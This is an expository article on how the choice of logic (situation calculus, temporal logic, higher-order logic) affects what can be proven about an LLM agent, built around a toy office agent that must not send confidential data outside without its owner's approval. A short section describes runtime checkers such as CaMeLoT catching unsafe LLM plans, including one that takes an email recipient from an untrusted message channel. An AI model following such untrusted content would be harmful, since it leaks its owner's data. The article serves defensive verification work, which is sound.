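# How the choice of logical foundation shapes what can be proven about agent behaviour

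## What it means to prove something about an agent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its makers require. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts. In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) makes the choices and calls tools such as a file reader or a mail program. Proving anything about an agent requires writing both the agent and the claim in a formal logic. The logic determines which claims one can state, which of them have proofs, and how much of the proving a machine can do.

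Four foundations are the main candidates. The situation calculus describes actions and their effects, mostly in first-order logic. Temporal logics describe what happens before or after an event and what stays true forever. Higher-order logic can also express properties of properties. In dependent type theory, a program's type can include a guarantee about its behaviour.

Harrison (2008), in *Theorem Proving for Verification*, described verification in three steps: model the system, formalise the specification, and prove that the model satisfies the specification. He then listed candidate formalisms, from propositional logic up to higher-order logic. The choice depends on what one wants to prove, so it helps to try every candidate on the same agent and the same claims.

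### The office agent

Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, programmed the same seller of oranges in six agent languages, and kept the seller simple so that it could be written in all six. The office agent below is just as simple, but its six properties differ in kind, and some logics cannot express some of them.

The office agent works for one owner. It reads files, answers the owner's requests and sends messages. Each file is either confidential or not, and each recipient is either inside the office or outside. Only five actions exist:

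| Action | Who acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| request(q) | owner | adds q to the open requests |
| approve(r) | owner | adds the outside recipient r to the approved list and lowers the flag |
| read(f) | agent | gives the agent the contents of f; raises the flag if f is confidential |
| answer(q) | agent | removes q from the open requests |
| send(m, r) | agent | delivers message m to recipient r |

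A state consists of the flag (up or down), the approved list, the open requests and the contents of the files. At the start the flag is down, the list is empty and no request is open. The agent is *blocked* from the moment it reads a confidential file until the owner's next approval, whichever recipient it names. The history determines whether the agent is blocked, and the agent uses the flag to record this.

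The agent answers only open requests. Its one guard lets it send to an outside recipient only when the flag is not set and that recipient is on the approved list. Its other choices are unrestricted, so an LLM could make them. For example, the agent may read any file or write to colleagues at any time.

This description is already a *model* as Uribe defines it in *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* for systems that interact with their surroundings: a set of states, a set of initial states, and a relation that determines which state can follow which. A *run* is a sequence of states and actions that the model allows, such as request(q), read(salaries), approve(auditor), send(summary, auditor), answer(q). Uribe takes runs to be infinite, since such systems need not terminate, and adds an idle step so that every run can continue.

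A *specification* is a formal statement φ of what the agent should do or avoid. The notation M ⊨ φ means that the model M satisfies φ, which in the simplest case means that φ is true of every run of M. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses the same symbol for a single plan, a finite sequence of tool calls that an LLM agent has produced. Checking such a plan covers only one run, while a proof about the model covers every run that the guard permits, including those nobody has yet seen.

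The contents of the model also limit what a proof can cover. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster check the decision-making part of a system in an unrestricted environment, and they state that their guarantees concern the system's decisions, not its overall effects. For the office agent, such a proof would cover which messages it sends, while the mail server's behaviour would remain an assumption.

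### Six properties

| Property | Wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent sends nothing outside while it is blocked. | an order of events |
| Recipient | A message goes to an outside recipient only if the owner has earlier approved that same recipient. | a match of data across time |
| Response | The agent eventually answers every request. | a promise about the future |
| Secrecy | If the owner approves nothing, what outsiders receive is the same whatever the confidential files contain. | a comparison of runs |
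| Veto | Whenever the agent is blocked, the owner is able to keep anything more from going outside. | an ability |
| Succession | An agent that replaces itself only by programs it has proved to satisfy the ordering property can prove that all its successors satisfy it. | a claim about a reasoner |

Neither the ordering property nor the recipient property implies the other. Without the guard, the agent could produce the run approve(bank), read(salaries), send(m, bank), which breaks the ordering property but respects the recipient property. It could also produce the run read(salaries), approve(auditor), send(m, rival), which does the reverse. A checker needs to remember only one bit for the ordering property, but may need to remember any number of names for the recipient property.

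A finite run can refute either of these. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) calls such properties safety properties ("nothing bad happens"), as opposed to liveness properties ("something good happens"). The response property is a liveness property, because however long a request has waited, the answer may still come. The guard does not guarantee it, since the model includes a run in which the agent reads files for ever. Proving it requires a fairness assumption, for example that the agent cannot pass over an available action for ever. Without the response property, though, the specification would be too easy to meet, because a program that never acts satisfies the ordering, recipient, secrecy and veto properties.

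A single run is not enough to determine whether an agent has the secrecy property. If an unguarded agent reads the salary file and then sends the lunch menu to a caterer, it breaks the ordering property, but whether it leaks anything depends on what it would have sent had the salaries been different. The guarded agent trivially has the secrecy property because it sends nothing outside without approvals, so the property is mainly useful for testing what a logic can state.

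The veto property holds if the owner has a way of acting that ensures nothing goes outside, whatever the agent does. A single run in which nothing goes outside doesn't establish this, because it might be luck. With the guard in place, the owner can ensure it by approving nothing. The succession property needs a variant of the office agent that can replace its own program, and it is the only one of the six properties about what an agent can prove.

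Specialists have tended to build a separate logic for each kind of claim. Fisher and colleagues use temporal logics for systems that change, logics of knowledge for information, and coalition logics for cooperation, and they combine these when an agent needs more than one. A more general foundation could express all these kinds of claim, but its proofs would be somewhat harder to automate.

### Two ways of proving

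Deductive proof derives the claim from axioms by rules of inference. The standard rule for a claim of the form "p always holds" is induction over actions, which requires showing that p holds at the start and that every action preserves it. For the ordering property, let p be "the agent has never sent anything outside while blocked". Induction on p alone fails because p can hold in a state where the agent is blocked but the flag is down, and sending a message outside from that state would make p false. No run reaches such a state, but p by itself does not exclude it.

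The remedy is to prove something stronger, namely p together with "the flag is up exactly when the agent is blocked":

- At the start the flag is down, the agent is not blocked, and it has sent nothing.
- request and answer affect neither the flag nor the block.
- read raises the flag and starts the block if the file is confidential, and otherwise changes neither.
- approve lowers the flag and ends the block.
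- send reaches an outsider only when the flag is down, which means that the agent is not blocked, so p survives.

That is a complete proof, and it holds for any number of files, requests and recipients. Uribe notes that a suitable stronger statement exists whenever p always holds. Finding it is the hard part, and for infinite models in general no algorithm decides whether a claim of this form is true.

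Model checking replaces derivation with search. Given a finite model and a temporal formula, an algorithm explores the states and decides whether every run satisfies the formula. In *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke quotes the argument he and Emerson made in 1981 that constructing a proof is unnecessary for finite-state concurrent systems, because a machine can determine the answer. If the formula fails, the machine also produces a run that violates it. Without the flag in the office agent's guard, for example, a model checker could return the run approve(bank), read(salaries), send(m, bank). A failed deduction normally provides no such counterexample, so the user has to work out whether the agent is wrong or the proof attempt was poor.

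The drawback of model checking is that the model can become very large. With ten outside recipients and ten possible requests, and with file contents ignored, the office agent has 2 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ states, about two million. Each additional recipient doubles that number. If there is no limit on recipients, the model is infinite and plain model checking does not apply. To check the ordering property, one can discard everything except the flag, and model checking in practice relies heavily on simplifications like this.

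### Soundness, completeness, decidability

A proof supports its conclusion only if its rules of inference are reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) calls an argument *derivable* if the rules lead from its premises to its conclusion, and *valid* if no interpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

A proof system is *sound* if every argument it can derive is valid. A system with a rule for inferring "all runs are safe" from "a thousand test runs were safe" would be unsound. A system is *complete* if it can derive every valid argument. First-order logic has proof systems that are both sound and complete, so if the ordering property follows from first-order axioms for the office agent, it can be derived from them.

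A class of questions is *decidable* if some algorithm always answers them correctly in finite time. Whether a finite model satisfies a temporal formula is decidable, but whether a first-order sentence is valid is not. A machine can list all derivations one by one and will find the right one if it exists, but if there is none it may search for ever. Validity is decidable in some small fragments of first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2007) reports Tarski's observation that this is so when equality is the only symbol.

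Completeness also depends on what "for all" may range over, which is what the *order* of a logic measures:

- First-order quantifiers range over things. "Every outside recipient who has received a message is approved": ∀r ((Outside(r) ∧ Received(r)) → Approved(r)).
- Second-order quantifiers also range over properties of things. "Any property that zero has, and that passes from each number to the next, belongs to every number": ∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y+1))) → ∀y X(y)).
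- Third-order quantifiers range over properties of properties. "The ordering property has some feature that the response property lacks": ∃Q (Q(Ordering) ∧ ¬Q(Response)). This is true, since a finite run can refute one and not the other.

Higher-order logic allows all of these and every level above them.

The second-order example is the principle of induction, which the proof about the flag used with states in place of numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), the induction axiom and two simple axioms about "the next number" describe the natural numbers and nothing else. But every first-order theory of the numbers also has unintended interpretations, and so does a first-order theory of "states reachable in finitely many actions".

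When "for all properties" means all of them, the logic gains this extra strength but has no proof system that is both sound and complete. Logicians can restore completeness by letting the quantifier range over a specified collection of properties (Henkin semantics), but this also readmits the unintended interpretations.

A theorem of a first-order theory holds in every interpretation of the theory, including the intended one. The unintended interpretations only stop us from proving truths that fail in some of them. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, is first-order, and people prove a great deal about programs in it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it concludes from the unintended interpretations that first-order logic is too weak to reason about a sufficiently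 general agent.

### Why no logic settles the question for every program

No logic or algorithm can decide, for every agent program, whether it has the ordering property, and the reason does not depend on the choice of logic.

If such a checker existed, it could solve the halting problem. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can write an agent that first runs *a* on *i* without touching a file or sending a message, and then, if that run finishes, reads the salary file and mails it to a stranger. This agent violates the ordering property exactly when *a* halts on *i*. The checker would therefore decide whether any program halts on any input, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

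The same trick works for almost any property of a program's behaviour. Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stating it in terms of the sets of numbers that programs list. For programs, it means that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. If we treat an agent's behaviour as a function from its observations to its actions, the theorem covers the first five properties of the office agent.

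This also limits what can be proven. If a sound logic with machine-checkable proofs contained a proof for every program that has the ordering property, one could search for a proof while checking finite runs for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, so together they would decide whether any given program has the property, which no checker can do. Therefore, in every such logic, some agent has the ordering property but cannot be proven to have it, and which agents these are depends on the logic.

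None of this rules out proofs about particular programs. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The five-line induction above is one such method. It assumes nothing about how the agent chooses, so it applies to any program, including an LLM, inside a guard that stops forbidden messages from leaving. The combined system has the ordering property even if nobody can predict what the program inside will attempt.

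Another way around the theorem is to check the program's text, which can be decidable because the theorem covers only properties of behaviour. For example, an agent whose code has no means of sending messages has the ordering property, and an algorithm can verify that the code has no such means. One can also restrict the class of programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to arbitrary AI models, but point out that infinitely many provably aligned models can be built from finitely many operations already proved to be aligned. They conclude that alignment should come from the architecture and not from inspection afterwards. That seems right for properties as precisely defined as the ordering property, but it is less clear what a proved operation would be when the property is "does what its owner meant".

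The theorem also does not apply to finite models, though verifying them can still take a lot of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the result that model checking for linear temporal logic, the most common temporal logic, is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. The paper acknowledges that such results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

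### Three measures

The *expressiveness* of a logic is the range of properties one can state in it. Clarke and colleagues call it arguably the most fundamental criterion, since a method is pointless if one cannot write down the property one needs. For the office agent, expressiveness means how many of the six properties a logic can state, and how directly, because a property that needs an elaborate encoding is easy to state incorrectly.

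*Automation* is the share of the proving that a machine can do. It tends to fall as the logic becomes more expressive, and Clarke and colleagues describe the choice of logic as a trade-off that takes some experience to judge. Dantas and colleagues found no way around this trade-off in their survey. No approach to LLM agents was at once sound, complete, scalable, and faithful to the meaning of the original requirements while still letting the agent do its work.

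*Closeness to the running agent* is how much of the real program the model includes. Harrison's talk described a chain linking the actual requirements to the formal specification, the specification to the design model, and the model to the actual system. A proof secures only the middle link, between the specification and the model. At one extreme, the model is a handmade sketch of the agent, like the table of five actions above. At the other, the proof covers the code that runs, and the main remaining doubts concern the machine, the tools and the surroundings.

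## Describing an agent's actions in first-order logic: the situation calculus

The table of five actions describes the office agent in English. The situation calculus turns such a table into logical axioms, which we can use to derive what holds after a given sequence of actions. McCarthy and Hayes developed it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) for a program that would decide what to do by proving that a strategy reaches its goal. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, and a *fluent* as a function of situations, such as whether it is raining at a certain place.

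Most later work treats a situation as a history instead, and *Foundations for the Situation Calculus* (Levesque, Pirri and Reiter, 1998) gives the logical foundations of that variant. The constant S0 stands for the empty history, and do(a, s) stands for the history s with action a added at the end. If the agent reads file f1 and the owner then approves recipient r1, the situation is do(approve(r1), do(read(f1), S0)), with the earliest action innermost. Different histories are different situations even if they leave the office in the same state, which suits the ordering property because it is about the order of events.

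Fluents take a situation as their last argument. The office agent needs the fluents Flag(s), Blocked(s), Approved(r, s) and Open(q, s), where Open(q, s) means that request q is open in situation s. Facts that no action changes, such as Confidential(f) and Outside(r), need no situation argument. Each action has a *precondition axiom*, which uses the predicate Poss to define when the action is possible. The axiom for answering is Poss(answer(q), s) ↔ Open(q, s). Poss(send(m, r), s) is always true, because the mail server accepts any message.

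### The frame problem and successor state axioms

When McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that one person could telephone another, their axioms did not imply that someone who looks up a number in the phone book still has a telephone afterwards. They had to add that as a premise, and they saw that with n actions and m fluents they might need mn such premises, a difficulty known as the *frame problem*. In *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter estimate the total at about twice the number of actions times the number of fluents, which would be 40 for the office agent.

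The solution in general use comes from Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*. For each fluent, one lists every way an action can make it true and every way an action can make it false. One then assumes that the lists are complete. Blocked becomes true when the agent reads a confidential file and false when the owner approves anyone, and the two lists combine into a single *successor state axiom*:

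```
Blocked(do(a, s))  ↔  ∃f (a = read(f) ∧ Confidential(f))
                      ∨ (Blocked(s) ∧ ¬∃r a = approve(r))
```

The agent is blocked after action a if a was reading a confidential file, or if the agent was already blocked and a was not an approval. Because the axiom quantifies over all actions, it also covers those that do not change the fluent. Answering a request is neither reading a confidential file nor giving an approval, so a blocked agent that answers a request stays blocked. This inference needs *unique names axioms*, under which actions with different names or different arguments are different actions.

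The other fluents work the same way:

```
Flag(do(a, s))         ↔  ∃f (a = read(f) ∧ Confidential(f))
                          ∨ (Flag(s) ∧ ¬∃r a = approve(r))
Approved(r, do(a, s))  ↔  a = approve(r) ∨ Approved(r, s)
Open(q, do(a, s))      ↔  a = request(q) ∨ (Open(q, s) ∧ a ≠ answer(q))
```

Flag, the agent's own record of the block, follows the same law as Blocked. Four successor state axioms and five precondition axioms now replace the 40 premises. In his full title, Reiter describes the solution as simple "(sometimes)". Lespérance and colleagues give one reason for the qualification, which is that the solution's basic form leaves out indirect effects. These arise when a constraint ties one fluent to another.

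A *basic action theory* combines these axioms with the unique names axioms, a description of S0 and some general axioms about situations. Reiter's book *Knowledge in Action* (2001) is still a standard reference for such theories, and *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) cites it for the language.

### Regression: answering questions about a given history

Suppose the initial description contains Confidential(f1) and ¬Blocked(S0), and leaves open whether f2 is confidential. *Regression* answers questions such as whether the agent is blocked after read(f1) followed by approve(r1). It repeatedly replaces fluents with the right-hand sides of their successor state axioms until S0 is the only situation left in the formula.

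```
Blocked(do(approve(r1), do(read(f1), S0)))
  ↔  ∃f (approve(r1) = read(f) ∧ Confidential(f))
     ∨ (Blocked(do(read(f1), S0)) ∧ ¬∃r approve(r1) = approve(r))
  ↔  false ∨ (Blocked(do(read(f1), S0)) ∧ false)
  ↔  false
```

The second line comes from the axiom for Blocked. In the third line, the first half is false by unique names, since an approval is not a reading. The last conjunct is also false, since approve(r1) is an approval, so the agent is not blocked. The same procedure reduces the inner formula Blocked(do(read(f1), S0)) to Confidential(f1) ∨ Blocked(S0), which is true, so the agent was blocked until the approval.

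Now let the agent also read f2, and write s2 for the history so far:

```
Blocked(do(read(f2), s2))
  ↔  ∃f (read(f2) = read(f) ∧ Confidential(f))
     ∨ (Blocked(s2) ∧ ¬∃r read(f2) = approve(r))
  ↔  Confidential(f2) ∨ (false ∧ true)
  ↔  Confidential(f2)
```

Regression has eliminated the history and reduced the question of whether the agent is blocked to one fact about the file. The initial description leaves that fact open, so the theory entails neither that the agent is blocked nor that it is not, and one would have to find out that fact to settle the question.

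Reiter proved the method sound and complete, meaning that the full theory entails a formula of this kind if and only if the initial description and the unique names axioms entail its regressed form (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024, *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*). The initial description and the axioms are both first-order, so first-order logic is enough for questions about a given finite history.

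### Where first-order logic stops

The ordering property is about every history the agent can produce. To state it, add a fluent Breach, which becomes true when a message goes outside while the agent is blocked and then stays true:

```
Breach(do(a, s))  ↔  (Blocked(s) ∧ ∃m ∃r (a = send(m, r) ∧ Outside(r)))
                     ∨ Breach(s)
```

Breach(S0) is false. If Run(s) means that s is a history the agent's program can produce, the ordering property is ∀s (Run(s) → ¬Breach(s)). Regression can check any one history, but it can't prove this property by checking each in turn, because there are infinitely many. Nor can it be applied directly to the variable s, which has no last action to work back from.

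What bridges the gap is induction over situations. In the form that Lin (2014), in *A First-Order Semantics for Golog and ConGolog under a Second-Order Induction Axiom*, uses, the axiom is:

```
∀P ( (P(S0) ∧ ∀a ∀s (P(s) → P(do(a, s))))  →  ∀s P(s) )
```

This is the second-order induction principle for numbers, applied to histories instead. It guarantees that every situation results from finitely many actions starting at S0.

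No set of first-order axioms can guarantee that every situation is reached from S0 by a finite sequence of actions. This follows from the compactness theorem, by which a set of first-order sentences has a model (here, an interpretation that makes the sentences true) if every finite part of the set has one. Let T be any set of first-order sentences that are true of the finite histories. We can introduce a new name c and add the sentences "c is not S0", "c is not one action away from S0", "c is not two actions away from S0", and so on for every number. Any finite part of this enlarged set has a model, because it rules out only finitely many lengths and any longer history can serve as c. By compactness, the whole set also has a model. In that model, all of T is true, but no finite sequence of actions reaches the situation c.

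A stray situation can have an infinite chain of predecessors with no first situation. Breach and Run can be true throughout this chain even though none of its actions is a forbidden message. This still satisfies the successor state axiom for Breach, because Breach was already true in each preceding situation. Without induction, the axioms therefore do not entail the ordering property, even for an agent that respects it.

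A first-order theory can recover some of the second-order axiom's strength by including a copy of the induction axiom for each first-order formula in place of P. This infinite list of axioms excludes the chain just described, because "no breach so far" is such a formula, and it is enough to prove the ordering property of the office agent. Compactness still applies to the list, so stray situations remain, and a claim can hold for all finite histories but fail at a stray situation. Defining "all finite histories" therefore requires the second-order axiom, but a particular safety proof may need only one first-order instance of it.

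### Programs over actions: Golog and ConGolog

An action theory describes which actions can happen and what effects they have, while a program specifies what a particular agent does. Golog is a programming language whose basic instructions are the actions of such a theory. Besides sequence and tests, it has nondeterministic constructs: δ1 | δ2 runs one program or the other, πx.δ runs δ for some value of x, and δ* repeats δ any number of times. *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque) adds concurrency, written δ1 ‖ δ2, which interleaves the actions of the two programs.

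```
agent   =  ( πf. read(f)
           | πq. answer(q)
           | πm. πr. (¬Outside(r) ∨ (¬Flag ∧ Approved(r)))? ; send(m, r) )*
owner   =  ( πq. request(q)  |  πr. approve(r) )*
office  =  agent ‖ owner
```

The question mark makes the condition before it a test. In the agent's part, the LLM makes the nondeterministic choices. The guard sits in the program and not in the precondition of send, because the forbidden message is physically possible and the agent merely refrains from sending it. (Reading preconditions as prohibitions causes trouble when one applies a proof to a running system.)

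Two predicates define how programs run. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) holds if one step of program δ in situation s can lead to situation s′ with δ′ left to run. Final(δ, s) holds if δ may stop in s. For a single action a, Trans requires that a is possible in s, s′ is do(a, s), and nothing is left to run. A sequence takes a step in its first part or, if that part is final, in its second. Golog's original definition related only the situation where a program starts to those where it ends, so it did not cover programs that never end. Trans can describe these programs one step at a time, and Run(s) can now mean that some chain of Trans steps leads from the program office in S0 to s.

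First-order logic again cannot define "some chain of steps", so De Giacomo and colleagues used second-order quantification for loops. Lin showed that loops need no second-order axiom beyond the induction axiom for situations. Given that axiom, first-order sentences can define loops by recursion on the length of the history.

The ordering property follows by the same induction used in the earlier informal proof about the flag. Let P(s) be the conjunction of Flag(s) ↔ Blocked(s) and Run(s) → ¬Breach(s). P(S0) holds, and every action preserves the first conjunct because Flag and Blocked have the same successor law. For the second conjunct, if do(a, s) is a run, then s is also a run, so by P(s) it contains no breach. A new breach would require a message to an outsider while Blocked(s) is true, but the program sends such a message only if its test finds Flag(s) false, in which case Blocked(s)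 is also false by the first conjunct.

The recipient property follows even more directly. The test requires Approved(r, s), and because the list starts empty, only an earlier approve(r) can make that true.

One step in the argument depends on how Trans treats tests. In De Giacomo and colleagues' original definition, a test is a separate step, and other programs may act between the test and the action it protects. This is harmless with one agent, because nothing the owner does raises the flag. But suppose two copies of the agent share the flag. The first finds it down, the second reads the salary file, and the first then sends its message to an approved outsider, which is a breach even though both copies obeyed the guard. Banihashemi and colleagues use a later definition in which the test and the send happen in a single step, so the proof covers any number of copies. An LLM agent that runs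 several tool calls in parallel likewise needs code that runs each check and the action it protects as one step.

Finding the right P was easy here, and software can sometimes do it. *Property persistence in the situation calculus* describes a method that replaces the induction axiom with a repeated calculation using only first-order reasoning. For the guarded agent, the calculation starts from "no breach so far" and determines what else must be true now for no permitted action to cause a breach. The added condition is that if the agent is blocked while the flag is down, nobody outside may be on the approved list. Repeating the step for this condition adds nothing, because reading a confidential file raises the flag and the only action that extends the list also ends the block. The calculation therefore stops with a usable invariant, though for other agents it may never stop.

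### Checking LLM agents against action descriptions

Formal preconditions can also be used to check whether each action an LLM agent chooses is possible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, using the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that gives each action a precondition and a list of effects. They set 50 tasks in five domains, from stacking blocks to assigning hospital beds, and ten of the tasks had no solution. The LLM saw only an English description. They used a hidden PDDL model to check whether each action was applicable and whether the plan reached the goal.

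Offline, four models returned a complete plan under one of six prompting strategies. Online, they acted through tools under one of three agent architectures, and an inapplicable action ended the episode. Over 1,800 episodes, the best offline combination solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks and the best online combination solved 40%. The environment does not explain the gap, because an online agent could have fetched the full description in four calls, planned as if offline and then carried out the plan. The researchers proved that this would do at least as well as planning offline.

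The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Failed preconditions ended about two thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks, both with a second LLM acting as critic (66%) and without one (67%). The systems recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%).

All four were older models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4o, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues draw a more durable conclusion about design, which is that a sound validator should stop inapplicable actions before they happen, and the LLM should not decide whether to check. The office agent's guard applies the same principle to the owner's rule.

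*Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and runtime enforcement, attaches a precondition and a postcondition to every tool. Its specifications are first-order formulas over a trace, a finite list of tool calls with their arguments and results. One could write the ordering property as "between any reading of a confidential file and any later message to an outsider there is an approval". First-order logic is adequate because each formula concerns one finite trace. But the trace contains only the agent's tool calls, so the owner's approvals would have to appear in it as a tool's result.

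An agent that acquires tools while running can violate Reiter's completeness assumption. Suppose the office agent loads a calendar tool that can send invitations with text to outsiders. Neither the axiom for Breach nor the guard covers invitations, so the proof remains valid for a model that no longer matches the agent. In *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, Ji (2026) treats loading and unloading a module of action laws as actions. The modules active before loading determine whether it is possible and what its direct effects are, while the new module's constraints already apply to the resulting state. Ji also gives sufficient conditions for a new module to leave existing behaviour unchanged, and compares finite models with recorded tool calls and component changes in three agent harnesses (the software around the LLM): DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands.

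### Strengths and tools

Much of the appeal of the situation calculus is that it requires little to be fixed in advance. The initial description may leave facts open, as it does for file f2, and De Giacomo and colleagues name this as a main difference between ConGolog and other formal models of concurrency. The number of objects can be infinite. The same action laws also apply to the guarded agent, an unguarded one and any other program that uses these five actions.

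Proofs about plans can also be reused across levels of detail. Banihashemi and colleagues map each high-level action to a program of low-level ones. For example, "send" could stand for connecting, uploading and confirming. If the high-level theory is a "sound abstraction" of the low-level one, any plan proven executable and successful at the high level has a low-level version that is also executable and successful.

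Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that the basic language does not cover durations, simultaneous actions or hidden actions by outsiders. ConGolog covers the last two only partly, by interleaving actions and representing outside actions explicitly. Situations are finite histories, so the response property, which concerns infinite runs, needs additional machinery. Secrecy involves comparing different initial file contents, which can be done with the calculus's extension for knowledge.

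The larger weakness is that reasoning in the situation calculus is hard to automate. In *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015) say that decidability results are rare and attribute this to the formalism's generality, though they prove that verification becomes decidable when every fluent holds of a bounded number of objects at a time. In their 2003 survey, Mascardi and colleagues found most executable logic languages so slow and hard to scale that they were suitable only for simple prototypes. Recent work on LLM agents tends to use related formalisms with better software. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used VAL, an existing validator for PDDL plans, and Ji translates finite theories into Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming with efficient solvers.

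Even researchers from the situation calculus tradition have moved to PDDL for experiments with LLMs. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) uses it because LLMs commonly see PDDL in training. The researchers asked GPT-4o to simplify detailed action descriptions, and checked the results with human experts, a planner and the plan validator VAL. GPT-4o made almost no errors when only dropping parameters, but more when merging alternative actions or whole sequences, and it handled actions better than the fluents that go with them. The paper leaves for future work a formal proof that the simplified descriptions are sound.

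## Temporal logic: checking every run of a finite model

Temporal logic describes infinite runs directly, so it can state the response property without the additions the situation calculus needs. If the model is finite, a program can also check a formula against every run automatically. However, the standard version has no variables for files, requests or recipients, only *propositions*, each of which is true or false at each position of a run.

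Five propositions are enough here: readconf (the agent reads a confidential file), approve (the owner approves anyone), sendout (the agent sends a message to an outsider), request and answer. Each is true at a position when the action it names happens there.

### Linear and branching time

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) combines propositions with "and", "or", "not" and operators for later positions in the same run:

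| Formula | True at a position if |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next position |
| F p | p holds now or at some later position |
| G p | p holds now and at every later position |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that |
| p W q | p U q holds, or q never comes and p holds for ever |

The ordering property becomes

```
G (readconf → (¬sendout W approve))
```

The part in the inner brackets means that the agent sends nothing outside before the next approval, or at all if no approval comes. The arrow requires this wherever the agent reads a confidential file, and G applies the whole condition to every position in the run. If we wrote U instead of W, the formula would also require the owner to approve something eventually after each reading. An agent that sent nothing would then still violate the formula if the owner never gave that approval.

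The response property is

```
G (request → F answer)
```

The formula requires that every request is eventually followed by an answer. It is too weak when several requests are open, because a single answer satisfies it for all of them. Giving each request its own pair of propositions and its own formula fixes this.

A model satisfies an LTL formula if every run does. *Computation tree logic* (CTL) instead describes the branching futures of each state. It pairs every temporal operator with an A ("on every run from here") or an E ("on some run from here"). The response property becomes AG(request → AF answer), and the ordering property becomes AG(readconf → A[¬sendout W approve]).

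CTL can also express AG EF approve, which means approval always remains possible. No LTL formula can express this, because it depends on what other runs could branch off from a state. Conversely, no CTL formula is equivalent to the LTL formula FG p, which means p holds forever from some point on.

### How a model checker decides

The standard method for LTL negates the formula and looks for a run that satisfies the negation. A run violates the ordering property if it satisfies F(readconf ∧ (¬approve U sendout)), meaning the agent reads a confidential file and later sends something outside with no approval in between.

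Next, the checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the negated formula. For the ordering property it needs three states and starts in "clear":

| State | readconf | approve | sendout | any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | blocked | clear | clear | clear |
| blocked | blocked | clear | violated | blocked |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

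This is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Its only accepting state is "violated", which a run can never leave, so the automaton accepts every run that reaches it.

The checker then combines the automaton with the model. Each combined state pairs a model state with an automaton state, and both move on the same action. If we keep only the flag from the office agent's model, there are six pairs. From (flag down, clear), reading a confidential file leads to (flag up, blocked), and an approval leads back. The guard rules out sendout while the flag is up, so no run reaches any other pair, and the ordering property holds. The two reachable pairs also establish that the flag is up exactly when the agent is blocked, a fact that a person had to think of in the proof by induction.

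Discarding the approved list is safe here because the reduced model allows every run of the original, plus some extra ones. If all of its runs satisfy the formula, the original runs do too. But a counterexample from the reduced model may be spurious. Suppose we remove the flag test from the guard. The checker might return read(salaries), send(m, bank), which the real agent cannot do because the bank is not on the list. If we add one bit for "someone is on the list", the next search returns approve(bank), read(salaries), send(m, bank), which is a genuine violation. This cycle is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

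The negated response property is F(request ∧ G ¬answer). Its automaton may move to an accepting state at any request and can stay there only while no answer comes. The checker looks for a reachable loop through that accepting state. In a finite model, if any run violates the formula, some violating run has a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. For the office agent, the checker could return a run in which the agent receives a request and then reads the same file forever.

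*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to plans that an LLM writes as short Python programs, before any tool runs. It turns each plan into a finite model, treating every loop as a free choice between repeating and stopping, and uses the model checker nuXmv to check rules written in CTL. One plan reads a message channel, has a second LLM extract Bob's email address from it, and sends an email to that address. This breaks the rule that recipients must come from a trusted source. nuXmv returns the steps that break the rule, and the first LLM uses them to repair the plan.

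One test used seven rules for a security team's agent and seven unsafe plans, each built to break one rule. The checker caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL, an existing defence that examines each tool call separately, caught one. The rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can check, so the result shows what temporal rules add but is little evidence of how often real plans need them. One of the rules, "confirm the host before isolating it", uses the until operator U, so it also rejects a harmless plan that neither confirms nor isolates the host.

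### What fairness assumptions repair

A fairness assumption can rule out the run in which the agent reads files forever. *Weak fairness* means that if an action is always available from some point on, the agent eventually takes it. An open request stays answerable until the agent answers it, so weak fairness for each answer action is enough to prove the office agent's response property.

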